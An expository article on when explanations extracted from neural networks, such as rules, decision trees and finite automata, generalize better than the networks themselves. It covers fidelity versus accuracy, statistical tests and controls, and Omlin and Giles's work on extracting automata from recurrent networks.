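# When an explanation generalizes better than the network it explains

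## What it means for an explanation to generalize better

Researchers often try to understand a trained neural network by building a simpler model of it and studying that, and sometimes the simpler model does the task better. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, to judge whether strings of 0s and 1s obey a certain grammar. They then extracted automata from the networks. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, far longer than any in the training data, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the smallest extracted automata that classified every training string correctly misclassified 0.02%.

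An automaton here is a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and incoming symbol. Omlin and Giles illustrate their method with a grammar that forbids three 0s in a row. Four states are enough for this grammar. Three track the current run of 0s (none, one or two), and the fourth is a dead end for strings that have broken the rule. A person can check such a machine by hand. Its table also works the same way at the thousandth symbol as at the tenth, whereas a recurrent network carries its state in a few real numbers that can drift as the string gets longer.

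The automaton can be right more often than the network, even though everything in it came from the network. This makes sense once we measure separately how often the automaton agrees with the network and how often it is right.

### Two kinds of test

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match the known answers on a set of examples, called the training data. The result is the original network. A simplified version is any model made from the original network by compressing it, removing parts, or restating it in another form, such as rules or a program. A simplified version that people run in place of the original network is a surrogate. Most simplified versions are never used this way, because their makers only want something readable.

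Generalization is accuracy on inputs outside the training data, and there are two different kinds. In an in-distribution test, the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Typically, the researcher sets aside a fifth of the examples before training and scores the network on them afterwards. In an out-of-distribution test, the inputs differ from the training data in some stated way, such as being longer or more deeply nested. Classical statistical learning theory gives guarantees only for in-distribution generalization. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on sequences of at most 16 symbols. A sequence of 100 symbols lies wholly outside its training distribution, so the guarantees do not apply.

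The difference matters because of shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but stop predicting it when the data change and the task stays the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training data and the in-distribution test data, the moons are smaller and the two shapes tend to appear in different places. A network can therefore solve the task by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. A standard fully connected network learned to use position. No in-distribution test can separate these three rules, but pixel counting fails on a test set with shapes of random size. The same problem occurs in practical benchmarks. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that classifiers for fake news and sarcasm relied on the length of the text.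 The usual 80/20 split cannot reveal this because the shortcut is present in both parts.

A simplified version of a network may generalize better than the original by discarding a shortcut and keeping the rest. It can also do so by removing imprecision. For example, a recurrent network's state drifts on long strings, and an automaton removes that drift by rounding. To find out which of these happened in a given case, researchers mostly use ablation, in which they switch off part of a network, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and see what changes.

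### Copying an error or correcting it

The two measures come from the literature on rule extraction, which since the late 1980s has tried to turn trained networks into readable rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defined them over a test set X. Let h(x) be the correct answer for input x, N(x) the network's answer and R(x) the answer that the extracted rules give. Then

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

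accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

where P is the share of inputs in X for which the inequality holds. The correct answer appears only in the formula for accuracy.

When Zhou wrote, researchers usually graded a set of rules on four criteria and tried to do well on all of them: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (rules from different training runs should classify alike) and comprehensibility (few rules, with few conditions each). Zhou objected that fidelity and accuracy conflict on any input t that the network gets wrong. Rules that give the network's answer on t lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He had already run into it in his own work, when an extraction algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity under another. He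 had no principled way to say which was better.

Zhou argued that the field had conflated two goals. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand how a trained network works, so the rules should be judged by their fidelity to the network, not their accuracy. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate model that people can read, whether or not its rules resemble the network. The Omlin and Giles automata succeed at the second goal. Zhou considered such a result undesirable for the first, because rules more accurate than the network "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

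That last remark goes a little too far. Rules that match a network on 95% of inputs describe its behaviour on those inputs, and anyone who has both models can look for mistakes in the other 5%. But Zhou is right that more accurate rules fail to reproduce the network's errors. Those errors are what matters to someone deciding whether to trust the network.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) applies the argument to agents, systems that act step by step in an environment and collect rewards. It distinguishes between building a readable "white box" agent for use and interpreting a "black box" agent that will stay in use. Bewley is blunter than Zhou, calling a white box that generalizes better "an actively bad result" when the goal is to understand the black box, because it may hide the black box's limitations.

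Accuracy and fidelity are also harder to measure for agents. A state has no single correct action, so accuracy is replaced by expected value, the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect to collect. Fidelity can be measured on the states that the black box visits, those that the white box visits, or a chosen set of critical states. The results can differ a good deal, because a single different action leads to a different next state and the two agents diverge from there. In driving experiments that Bewley cites, the largest decision trees matched the original driving policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

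### How much better it can be

For ordinary classification, fidelity puts a hard limit on the improvement. Each model's accuracy is the share of inputs that both models get right plus the share that it alone gets right. Subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the common part:

accuracy of simplified version − accuracy of network = P(simplified right, network wrong) − P(simplified wrong, network right)

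The models disagree on every input in the two right-hand groups, and the total share of inputs on which they disagree is 1 − fidelity. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most 1 − fidelity.

If a network is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and a simplified version agrees with it on 950, the simplified version's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It scores 95% if all 50 disagreements are on inputs the network gets wrong and the simplified version gets right, and 85% if they are all on inputs the network gets right. The simplified version also cannot correct more errors than the network makes, so it can improve on a network with 98% accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

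When a question has only two possible answers, either the network or its simplified version must be right whenever they disagree. The simplified version is then more accurate than the network exactly when it is right in more than half of the disagreements. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports the figures needed to calculate how many of the disagreements each model gets right. Their algorithm, TREPAN, can query a network any number of times and builds a decision tree of at most 15 internal nodes from the answers. The last two columns below follow from the first three by the identity.

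| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Tree right, network wrong | Tree wrong, network right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 1.60% | 4.30% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 2.45% | 5.15% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 1.35% | 2.75% |

The trees corrected the networks' mistakes on more than 5% of the promoter examples, but in all four tasks they more often gave a wrong answer where the network was right. When tree and network disagreed, the tree was right about 40% of the time on promoters and 27% of the time on heart disease.

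In-distribution, a simplification is normally less accurate than the network it explains. If a simplification flips 50 of 1,000 two-way answers at random, and the network is right 90% of the time, about 45 of the flips will hit correct answers and 5 will hit errors, so accuracy falls to 86%. To be more accurate than the network, a simplification has to flip wrong answers far more often than random flipping would. On out-of-distribution inputs, where the same network might be right only 60% of the time, this bias can be much weaker, and there are more errors to correct.

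Other recent work finds the same in-distribution deficit with different methods. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested four standard methods that describe how each input feature affects a model's output, using the sum of the described effects as a predictor. On held-out data, these predictors scored between 0.845 and 0.895 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The original models, which included neural networks and three other types, averaged 0.917. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict a quantity instead of a class and found simple stand-ins that fitted the network closely but did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

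### Why a perfect copy cannot win

At 100% fidelity, the bound is zero and the explanation and the network have equal accuracy. A simplified version that generalizes better than its network must therefore be partly unfaithful to it. The important questions are which answers changed and why those changed rather than others.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) shows that a more faithful copy can also generalize worse in distillation, the practice of training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". In one experiment, a student with the same architecture as its teacher learned to copy the teacher's outputs on a standard set of small images. With few imitation examples, the student was more accurate than the teacher on in-distribution test images. With more examples, it copied the teacher more faithfully, and its accuracy fell back towards the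 teacher's. When the teacher was stronger, an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Copying more faithfully helps when the teacher is much better than the student would have become alone. In language models, the link between fidelity and accuracy can be weak. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports no statistically significant correlation between a student's performance on mathematical reasoning tasks and its agreement with the teacher.

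The bound holds for one test set at a time. A simplified version may have 100% fidelity to the network on in-distribution inputs and still disagree with it on longer ones. It can also make mistakes on familiar inputs and still be more accurate than the network on unfamiliar ones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) extracted automata that scored 93% and 98% on short strings, where their networks scored 100%, but the automata beat the networks on longer strings. The bound doesn't hold for agents, because one changed action can alter all later rewards.

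Fidelity is also easy to misread. Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree often. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs. Two accurate models can also agree often merely because both are often right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of independently trained models with 75% and 95% accuracy, which must agree on at least 70% of inputs although neither is a copy of the other. They suggest training a second student on an unrelated teacher and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does. If it does, the first student's agreement with its teacher is not evidence of successful copying.

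### Three ways to simplify

Simplified versions differ in what they discard, and so in how they might come to be better than the original.

Abstraction into symbols replaces all or part of the network with an automaton, a decision tree, a formula or a program. This removes small numerical differences, because symbols are discrete. Formulas and some programs still contain constants, which researchers often adjust to the data after extraction. This step, called refitting, can change the result a great deal. LIME, one of the methods that Selbæk and Hammer tested, scored 0.540 at reproducing the original models before refitting and 0.762 after, where 1 is a perfect match. If a refitted formula outperforms its network, some of the improvement may come from the data rather than from anything in the network.

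Compressing a network's representations restricts its internal activity while the network still runs. A researcher might record that activity on a sample of inputs, find the few directions along which it varies most, and discard the rest. This simplification is data-dependent, because another sample would give other directions. A direction that hardly varies on the sample may carry noise or something the network uses only on unusual inputs, and it is hard to tell which from an in-distribution test.

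Removing parts of a network means deleting or ablating individual weights, neurons or larger components. Ablation replaces a component's value with another, which researchers have to choose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is an arbitrary choice, since a component's neutral state need not be zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on a different, deliberately altered input. Researchers call a small set of components a circuit if it can carry out one behaviour while the rest of the network stays ablated.

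Work on circuits uses a measure called faithfulness, which is easy to confuse with fidelity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) computes it as the circuit's average performance divided by the whole network's, after subtracting from each the performance left when everything is ablated. Faithfulness therefore compares averages, not individual answers. If a network and a circuit each get 90 of 100 inputs right, with no errors in common, the circuit's faithfulness is 1 if performance is measured by accuracy, but its fidelity is only 80%. A faithfulness above 1 would mean that the circuit outperforms the whole network.

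*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision models were spread through the whole network. Shallow layers were mostly responsible for encoding the misleading feature, and deep layers were mostly responsible for losing the useful ones. If shortcuts are spread out in other kinds of network too, ablating a single component will seldom remove one cleanly, even when this improves generalization.

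## How to make the comparison fair

A researcher comparing a simplified version with its network must choose, among other things, which inputs to test, how large to make the simplified version and how long to train the network. Any one of these choices can by itself produce the finding that the simplified version generalizes better. A fair comparison requires fixing them before the test, then running control experiments to check the more mundane explanations that remain.

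### Choices to make before the test

Researchers can avoid mistaking luck for better generalization by naming one distribution shift, and its size, before testing. Inputs can differ from the training data in many ways, and a simplified version of the network will do better on some of them by luck. If the two models are equally good and a researcher tries 20 independent shifts, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one test shows a difference is 64%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number.

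The researcher also has to choose a simplified version, because most extraction methods produce many candidates of different sizes. This choice should use only in-distribution data. Picking the candidate that scores best on the out-of-distribution test fits the simplified version to that test, an advantage the network didn't have. Omlin and Giles avoided this by taking the smallest automaton that fitted every training string, which required no long strings.

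The results should include the accuracy of both the network and the explanation, and the explanation's fidelity to the network, separately for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Zhou would keep only accuracy or fidelity, depending on the goal, but anyone who claims that an *explanation* generalizes better needs both. High in-distribution fidelity is evidence that the explanation describes the network. Without it, the "explanation" could be an unrelated model that happens to be good at the task.

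### Testing the disagreements

Only the items that exactly one model gets right can separate the two. Let b be the number of items that only the simplified version gets right, and c the number that only the network gets right. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these b + c items is like a coin flip. The machine-learning researcher Raschka recommends a test built on this idea, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the statistic as

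(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the models are equally accurate, this statistic exceeds 3.84 less than 5% of the time. The −1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) leaves it out, which matters mainly in small samples. If b is 4 and c is 0, the uncorrected statistic is 4, which passes the threshold, although four fair coins all land the same way 12.5% of the time. With so few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly.

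With a small dataset, the test can detect only large improvements. Even if every disagreement favours the simplified version, at least six are needed for significance at the 5% level. On a test set of 106 items, six disagreements amount to an improvement of almost 6 percentage points.

McNemar's test compares one trained network with one simplified version of it, but researchers usually want to show that this kind of extraction tends to improve this kind of network. Networks can differ a good deal if they start from different random weights or train on slightly different data. Dietterich points out that McNemar's test measures neither source of variation, and Nadeau and Bengio observe that most significance tests in machine learning don't account for the choice of training set. A researcher can instead train several networks from different random seeds, extract a simplified version from each,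 and measure how often the simplified version generalizes better and by how much.

Dietterich compared five tests and found that only McNemar's had an acceptable rate of false positives for an algorithm that can run only once. If the algorithm can run ten times, he recommends splitting the data in half five times, and for each split, training on each half and testing on the other.

### Was it only overfitting?

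A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Simplification may remove some of those quirks, but better training may also do so. A control is to retrain the network with stronger regularization (any measure that discourages overfitting) and check whether the simplified version still generalizes better.

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* did this with networks trained on DNA sequences. Their method, KBANN, turns rough rules written by experts into a network. Each rule becomes a unit, each of its conditions becomes a link with a large weight, and extra links with small weights leave room for learning. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Training on examples then adjusts the weights.

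Towell and Shavlik turned the trained network back into M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. For each unit, their algorithm groups links of similar weight, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, and deletes groups that cannot change whether the unit switches on. It then retrains the units' thresholds with the weights frozen and writes each unit as a rule.

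In one example, a unit switches on when its total input exceeds 10.9. Three inputs, A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, and four others have weights of about 1.1. Any two of A, C and F add up to 12.2, which is enough to switch the unit on. One of them plus all four of the others adds up to only 10.5. The four smaller inputs therefore never affect whether the unit switches on, and the algorithm rewrites the unit as the rule "at least 2 of A, C and F". The algorithm assumes that units are almost fully on or off and that they keep their original meaning during training, so it does not work on ordinary networks that start from random weights.

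Towell and Shavlik used two tasks. The first was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences of 57 bases, half of which were promoters. The experts' rules required exact matches and classified all 106 as non-promoters, so they were right 50% of the time. The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it cuts out. The three classes were boundaries from kept to cut DNA, boundaries from cut to kept DNA, and neither. The initial rules classified 61% of the 1,000 examples correctly.

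With so few examples, they relied on tenfold cross-validation. This method splits the data into ten equal parts and, for each part, trains a network on the others and tests it on that part. In their final procedure, they trained on eight parts, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last. They repeated this with new splits, eleven times in their first account and ten in their 1993 account, and averaged the results.

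The early results favoured the rules. In *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, Towell (1991) reported with some surprise that the rules were often more accurate on unseen examples than the networks they explained. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) found that rules for splice junctions did worse than the networks on training examples but slightly better on test examples, as one would expect if the networks had overfitted. In Towell and Shavlik's early tests, the rules beat the networks on both tasks with 99% confidence.

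Then they changed the training to reduce overfitting. The networks improved while the rules' accuracy hardly changed, and the difference was no longer statistically significant on either task. The rules' advantage disappeared on promoters, though the rules still had a slightly lower test error on splice junctions in the 1993 results.

This control is good because it tests one specific rival explanation and leaves the extraction method unchanged. The result suggests that extraction had mostly acted as a regularizer. Even the original 99% confidence may have been too high, because Towell and Shavlik used paired t-tests on cross-validation results, and Dietterich later found that a t-test on tenfold cross-validation gives somewhat too many false positives.

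The same control can give different results on different data. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) studied pruning, which deletes weights from a network and usually trains it further in the process. On standard image data, unpruned networks given the same extra training did as well as the best pruned ones or better. When some of the training labels were deliberately corrupted, extra training alone often fell short. For one architecture, VGG-16, test error was 3.6% to 34.2% worse than with pruning. Removing weights itself helped on the corrupted data, because a smaller network was less able to memorize wrong labels.

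A network can be a weak baseline for reasons other than overfitting. Comparisons with control programs have also been disputed because nobody had tuned the neural baselines properly.

### Which answers the rules changed

Towell and Shavlik (1993) report fidelity on the training examples separately for those the network got right and those it got wrong. SUBSET is an older extraction method that searches for combinations of links sufficient to switch a unit on.

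| Task | Method | Overall agreement | When network right | When network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The published 99% must be slightly off, since an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in both groups. Still, the rules clearly differed from the network far more often when it was wrong, which is the bias a simplification needs to beat its network.

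The promoter task has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The M-of-N rules corrected about 90% of the network's training errors and spoiled about 2% of its correct answers. At those rates, the rules improve training accuracy only if the network misclassifies more than about 2.2% of the training examples. The splice-junction task has three classes, so a changed answer could still be wrong. These figures come from training examples, so they don't show how many corrections carried over to new ones.

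### Did the network contribute anything?

A set of rules may do well because rules suit the task, in which case the network was unnecessary. To check, a researcher can fit the same class of simple model directly to the training data. If the class differs, the form of the rules could explain the difference in results. Towell and Shavlik's rules did better on promoters than those of EITHER, a program that revises expert rules from examples without a network. But EITHER could write only strict rules, in which every condition must hold, and it takes 35 strict rules to express one 3-of-7 rule. Towell and Shavlik argued in 1993 that this restriction could not explain their advantage, since strict rules can express the same thing at greater length.

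*Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules* (Baffes and Mooney, 1993) tested this by giving EITHER's successor the ability to adjust M. The new program was significantly more accurate than EITHER and about as accurate as KBANN, although the comparison with KBANN is indirect because the figures come from different subsets of the data. Still, EITHER seems to have been held back mainly by its inability to use thresholds, even if strict rules can express them in principle.

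In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega went further and trained nothing. Ortega took the experts' rules, dropped one condition that earlier learning systems and an expert had found useless, and let each remaining pattern miss any two of its bases. This classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, or 93.4%, about as well as the learning systems of the time. Ortega had picked the number two by looking at all 106 sequences, which makes the result look better than it should. But when a program chose that number from 85 training examples, it still averaged 92.5% on the other 21. On this task, the network seems to have added very little to what the experts' rules could do when applied more loosely.

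Ortega's note also illustrates another control, which is to compare against random simplifications of equal size. There are 388,800 ways to choose a value of M for every pattern in the rules. A random choice scores 76.5% on average, and only 1.3% of the choices reach 93.4%. So the M-of-N form accounts for much of the improvement over the original 50%, but a good choice of M still matters. For a pruned network, the equivalent is to delete the same number of weights at random. If random deletions improve accuracy just as much, the researcher's method of choosing weights doesn't explain the improvement.

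*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. In its demonstration, a simple classifier fitted to the internal activity of an untrained language model predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with nontrivial accuracy. Information from the text still passed through the untrained model, and the classifier learned from the labels how to use it to predict sentiment.

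Refitting raises the same difficulty, and Towell and Shavlik refitted when they retrained the thresholds. Researchers should report the simplified version's score both before and after refitting. This matters even more for physics formulas, because much of their accuracy depends on the constants.

The training and test data should have the same class proportions, or the report should give accuracy for each class. The experts' promoter rules, which classified every sequence as a non-promoter, would have scored 90% on a test set with nine non-promoters for every promoter. Extracted automata have the same problem when the share of valid strings changes with string length.

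### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher trains a network to recognize promoters in one species of bacterium and extracts M-of-N rules from it. Before testing, she specifies that the shift will be to a second species, and she fixes the size of the rule set using validation data from the first. She then tests the network and the rules on 10,000 new sequences from each species, half of them promoters, without refitting the rules.

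| Test set | Network accuracy | Rules accuracy | Fidelity | Only rules right | Only network right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First species | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 30 | 80 |
| Second species | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 900 | 400 |

McNemar's statistic is (50 − 1)² / 110 = 21.8 for the first species, in the network's favour, and (500 − 1)² / 1,300 = 191.5 for the second, in the rules' favour. Both are far above 3.84. The rules describe the network well on familiar sequences, though they do slightly worse than the network there, and they do clearly better than it on the new species.

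Whether the rules beat the network also depends on the share of promoters in the test set. On the second species, the network is right on 80% of promoters and 80% of non-promoters, while the rules, which reject more sequences, are right on 75% and 95%. The rules would have led by 11 percentage points if 80% of the test sequences had been non-promoters, but trailed by 1 if 80% had been promoters.

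The researcher now trains ten networks from different seeds and extracts rules from each. The rules win in nine of the ten pairs, which would happen to one side or the other only about 2% of the time if each pair were a coin flip. Average accuracies on the second species, with the controls, are:

| Model | Accuracy on second species |
|---|---|
| Original network | 80.0% |
| Extracted rules | 84.1% |
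| Extracted rules after refitting | 86.0% |
| M-of-N rules fitted directly to the data | 81.0% |
| Random M-of-N rules of the same size | 62.0% |
| Network with stronger regularization | 82.5% |
| Rules extracted from that network | 84.3% |

The random rules score far lower, so simplicity alone does not explain the result. The extracted rules beat directly fitted ones by 3.1 points even before refitting, so the network contributed something. Refitting adds another 1.9 points, which should be credited to the data.

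Regularization weakens the original claim the most. It cuts the rules' lead from 4.1 points to 1.8, so more than half of the lead came from training the network badly. Suppose also that the rules now win in only eight of the ten pairs. A split at least that lopsided happens by chance about 11% of the time, so she would need to train more networks before claiming that the rules generalize better than a well-trained one.

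## Replacing a recurrent network with a finite automaton

In Towell and Shavlik's DNA experiments, better training removed most of the rules' advantage over the networks. Automata extracted from recurrent networks have a stronger record on a harder test. Researchers train the networks on short strings, then test both the networks and the automata on strings up to a hundred times as long. On some languages, the network gets almost every long string wrong while the automaton makes no mistakes. This advantage comes partly from rounding off the network's internal states and partly from choosing well among several candidate automata. Omlin and Giles's experiment can be used to separate these two effects.

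### Two machines that read one symbol at a time

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the string in its state neurons, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Each new symbol changes these values. In the networks that Omlin and Giles used, the new value of state neuron i is

Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σ Wᵢⱼₖ · Sⱼ(t) · Iₖ(t) ), summed over all j and k

Here Sⱼ(t) is the value of state neuron j after t symbols, and Iₖ(t) is 1 if the next symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise. The W's are the weights, and g is an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Since only one Iₖ is 1 at a time, the network in effect has a separate table of weights for each symbol. After the last symbol, the network classifies the string as valid if the value of one particular state neuron is above 0.5.

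An automaton is deterministic if its transition table lists at most one next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. One of its states is the start state, and some are accepting states. A string is valid if it takes the automaton from the start state to an accepting state. The regular languages are the sets of strings that these automata can recognize.

Both machines compute their next state from the current state and the next symbol. The automaton has a handful of possible states, while the network's state can be any point in a continuous space. The extraction method relies on Omlin and Giles's observation that the points a trained network visits tend to form clusters. They guessed that each cluster corresponds to one automaton state.

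### Extracting the automaton

The method has four steps.

1. Divide the range of each state neuron into q equal intervals. With N neurons, this cuts the space of network states into q^N regions, each of which is a possible automaton state.
2. Start from the network's initial state and feed it each symbol in turn, noting which region it lands in. When the network enters a region for the first time, keep that exact point as the region's representative and feed each symbol to it later. When it enters a region that the search has already visited, record the transition and go no further. The search is breadth-first, so it deals with all strings of one symbol before any of two.
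3. When no new regions turn up, minimize the automaton by merging states that no continuation of the string can tell apart. A standard algorithm does this and gives the unique smallest automaton for the same language.
4. Repeat with q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the smallest automaton that classifies every training string correctly.

Omlin and Giles work through an example with two state neurons, q = 3 and the rule against three 0s in a row, so the grid has nine regions. The network starts in region 1, which is accepting. A 1 leaves it there and a 0 takes it to region 2. (The paper's text swaps these two symbols, but then the automaton would accept 000.) From region 2, a 0 leads to region 3 and a 1 leads to region 4. The search then finds regions 5 and 6, after which every transition leads to a region already found, so it never reaches the other three.

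Minimization reduces the six states to four. Region 4, for example, merges with region 1. After reading 01, the network is in region 4 and the current run of 0s has length zero, as it did at the start, so the same continuations are valid.

The search matters because the grid quickly becomes too large to check in full. Eight neurons with q = 10 give 100 million regions, and a trained network visits only a small fraction of them.

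### The 1996 experiment

*Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) is one of the early reports of an automaton outperforming the network it was extracted from. In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the group had a program generate a random 10-state language and trained networks on it without looking at the correct automaton. The extracted automaton depended on q, the number of intervals into which each neuron's range was divided. Most of the automata were very large, but one with 10 states turned up repeatedly. The researchers guessed that it was the correct one, then checked and confirmed it. It classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, while the networks usually misclassified under 1% of them.

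That was a handful of networks. Omlin and Giles repeated the experiment on a scale that allows averages. They again used a random language whose smallest automaton has 10 states, and listed 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, shortest first, alternating between valid and invalid ones. They trained 25 networks with eight state neurons on all 1,000 strings, another 25 on the first 700, and so on down to 50. From each network they extracted automata with every q from 2 to 10 and threw out those that got any training string wrong. The survivors are the "consistent" automata. These are the average error rates on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each:

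| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The top row is the famous result, but its last column deserves more attention than it usually gets. The other consistent automata were extracted from the same networks by the same method. They are just as discrete as the smallest one and also classify every training string correctly, yet their error rate was only 4% lower than the networks'. Choosing the smallest automaton cut the error rate by a factor of about 200.

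The picture is a little kinder to discretization on shorter strings. After training on 1,000 strings, the error rates by length were:

| Test strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

On strings of 100 symbols, any consistent automaton did clearly better than the network on average. But the larger automata got worse as the strings got longer. An automaton with a wrong entry in its transition table makes mistakes only on strings that use that entry, and longer strings are more likely to use it, so an automaton generalizes to any length only if its table is right.

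Omlin and Giles explain the success of the smallest automata by Occam's razor. Large automata tend to fit accidental features of the training strings. This is plausible, but the task also favored small automata because the true language came from a machine with only 10 states. For a language that needs hundreds of states, the smallest automaton consistent with a few training strings could easily be too small.

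The rule also needs enough data. With 300 training strings, the smallest automaton still halved the network's error rate, but it got one in eight long strings wrong. With 100, it got more than a third of them wrong, which is too many for it to be useful. With 50, it did slightly worse than the larger automata, though the difference was within the margin of error. The paper's conclusion that the smallest consistent automaton "always outperformed the trained network" is also slightly overstated. After training on 100 strings, the average error rates on strings of up to 15 symbols were 38.09% for the network and 38.19% for the automaton.

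Omlin and Giles did not try learning an automaton from the training strings without a network, one of the controls described earlier. They concede that recurrent networks may not be the best tools for learning regular languages. Finding an automaton that fits a set of strings is easy, but finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general. The network may have served mainly as a good way to search for it.

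### Why the network drifts

The networks did worse on long strings because their states are unstable. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this in reverse, by setting a network's weights by hand to imitate a known automaton. Each automaton state has its own neuron, which should be near 1 when the automaton is in that state and near 0 otherwise. The weights that matter are all +H or −H, so a single number H controls how strongly the network maintains its state.

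Leaving aside interference from other neurons, a signal x becomes

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((H/2)(1 − 2x)))

after each symbol. Suppose that the signal starts at 1 and H is 3. After one symbol it is 0.82, then 0.72, then 0.66, and it goes on falling towards 0.5. A signal that starts at 0 rises towards 0.5 in the same way. After enough symbols, nothing in the neuron's value shows whether it started high or low. With H = 7, the signal drops to 0.97 and settles at 0.96, where it stays however long the string is.

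The slope of h at x = 0.5 is H/4, so when H is below 4 the function pulls every signal towards the middle. When H is above 4, it pushes signals away from the middle towards two stable values, one high and one low. In a full network, small leftover signals from other neurons add up, so H has to be larger. Omlin and Giles built a 100-state automaton into a network of 101 state neurons and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. The error rate fell steeply as H rose from 5 to 6, and the network made no errors when H was above 6.3.

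Training on short strings does little to make a recurrent network's weights strong enough to keep a signal from fading, because a signal that fades slowly can still be on the right side of 0.5 after ten symbols.

Extraction removes this fading. Each entry in the automaton's table records one step from a region's representative point. Wherever that step lands in the next region, the automaton continues from that region's representative point, so small deviations vanish after every symbol instead of adding up. Making a transformer's attention "hard", so that it picks one position instead of blending several, is a similar discretization.

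If instability is the problem, rounding the states inside the network should also help. Omlin and Giles cite two teams that tried this. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the smooth function g with a staircase when the network classified strings, and Das and Mozer pulled the network's states towards cluster centres during training. Both teams reported better generalization without using an automaton.

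Some trained networks don't drift. *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) describes networks that correctly recognize strings of any length when trained on enough examples to determine the language. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) reports that networks with a different architecture, trained on short strings, often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000.

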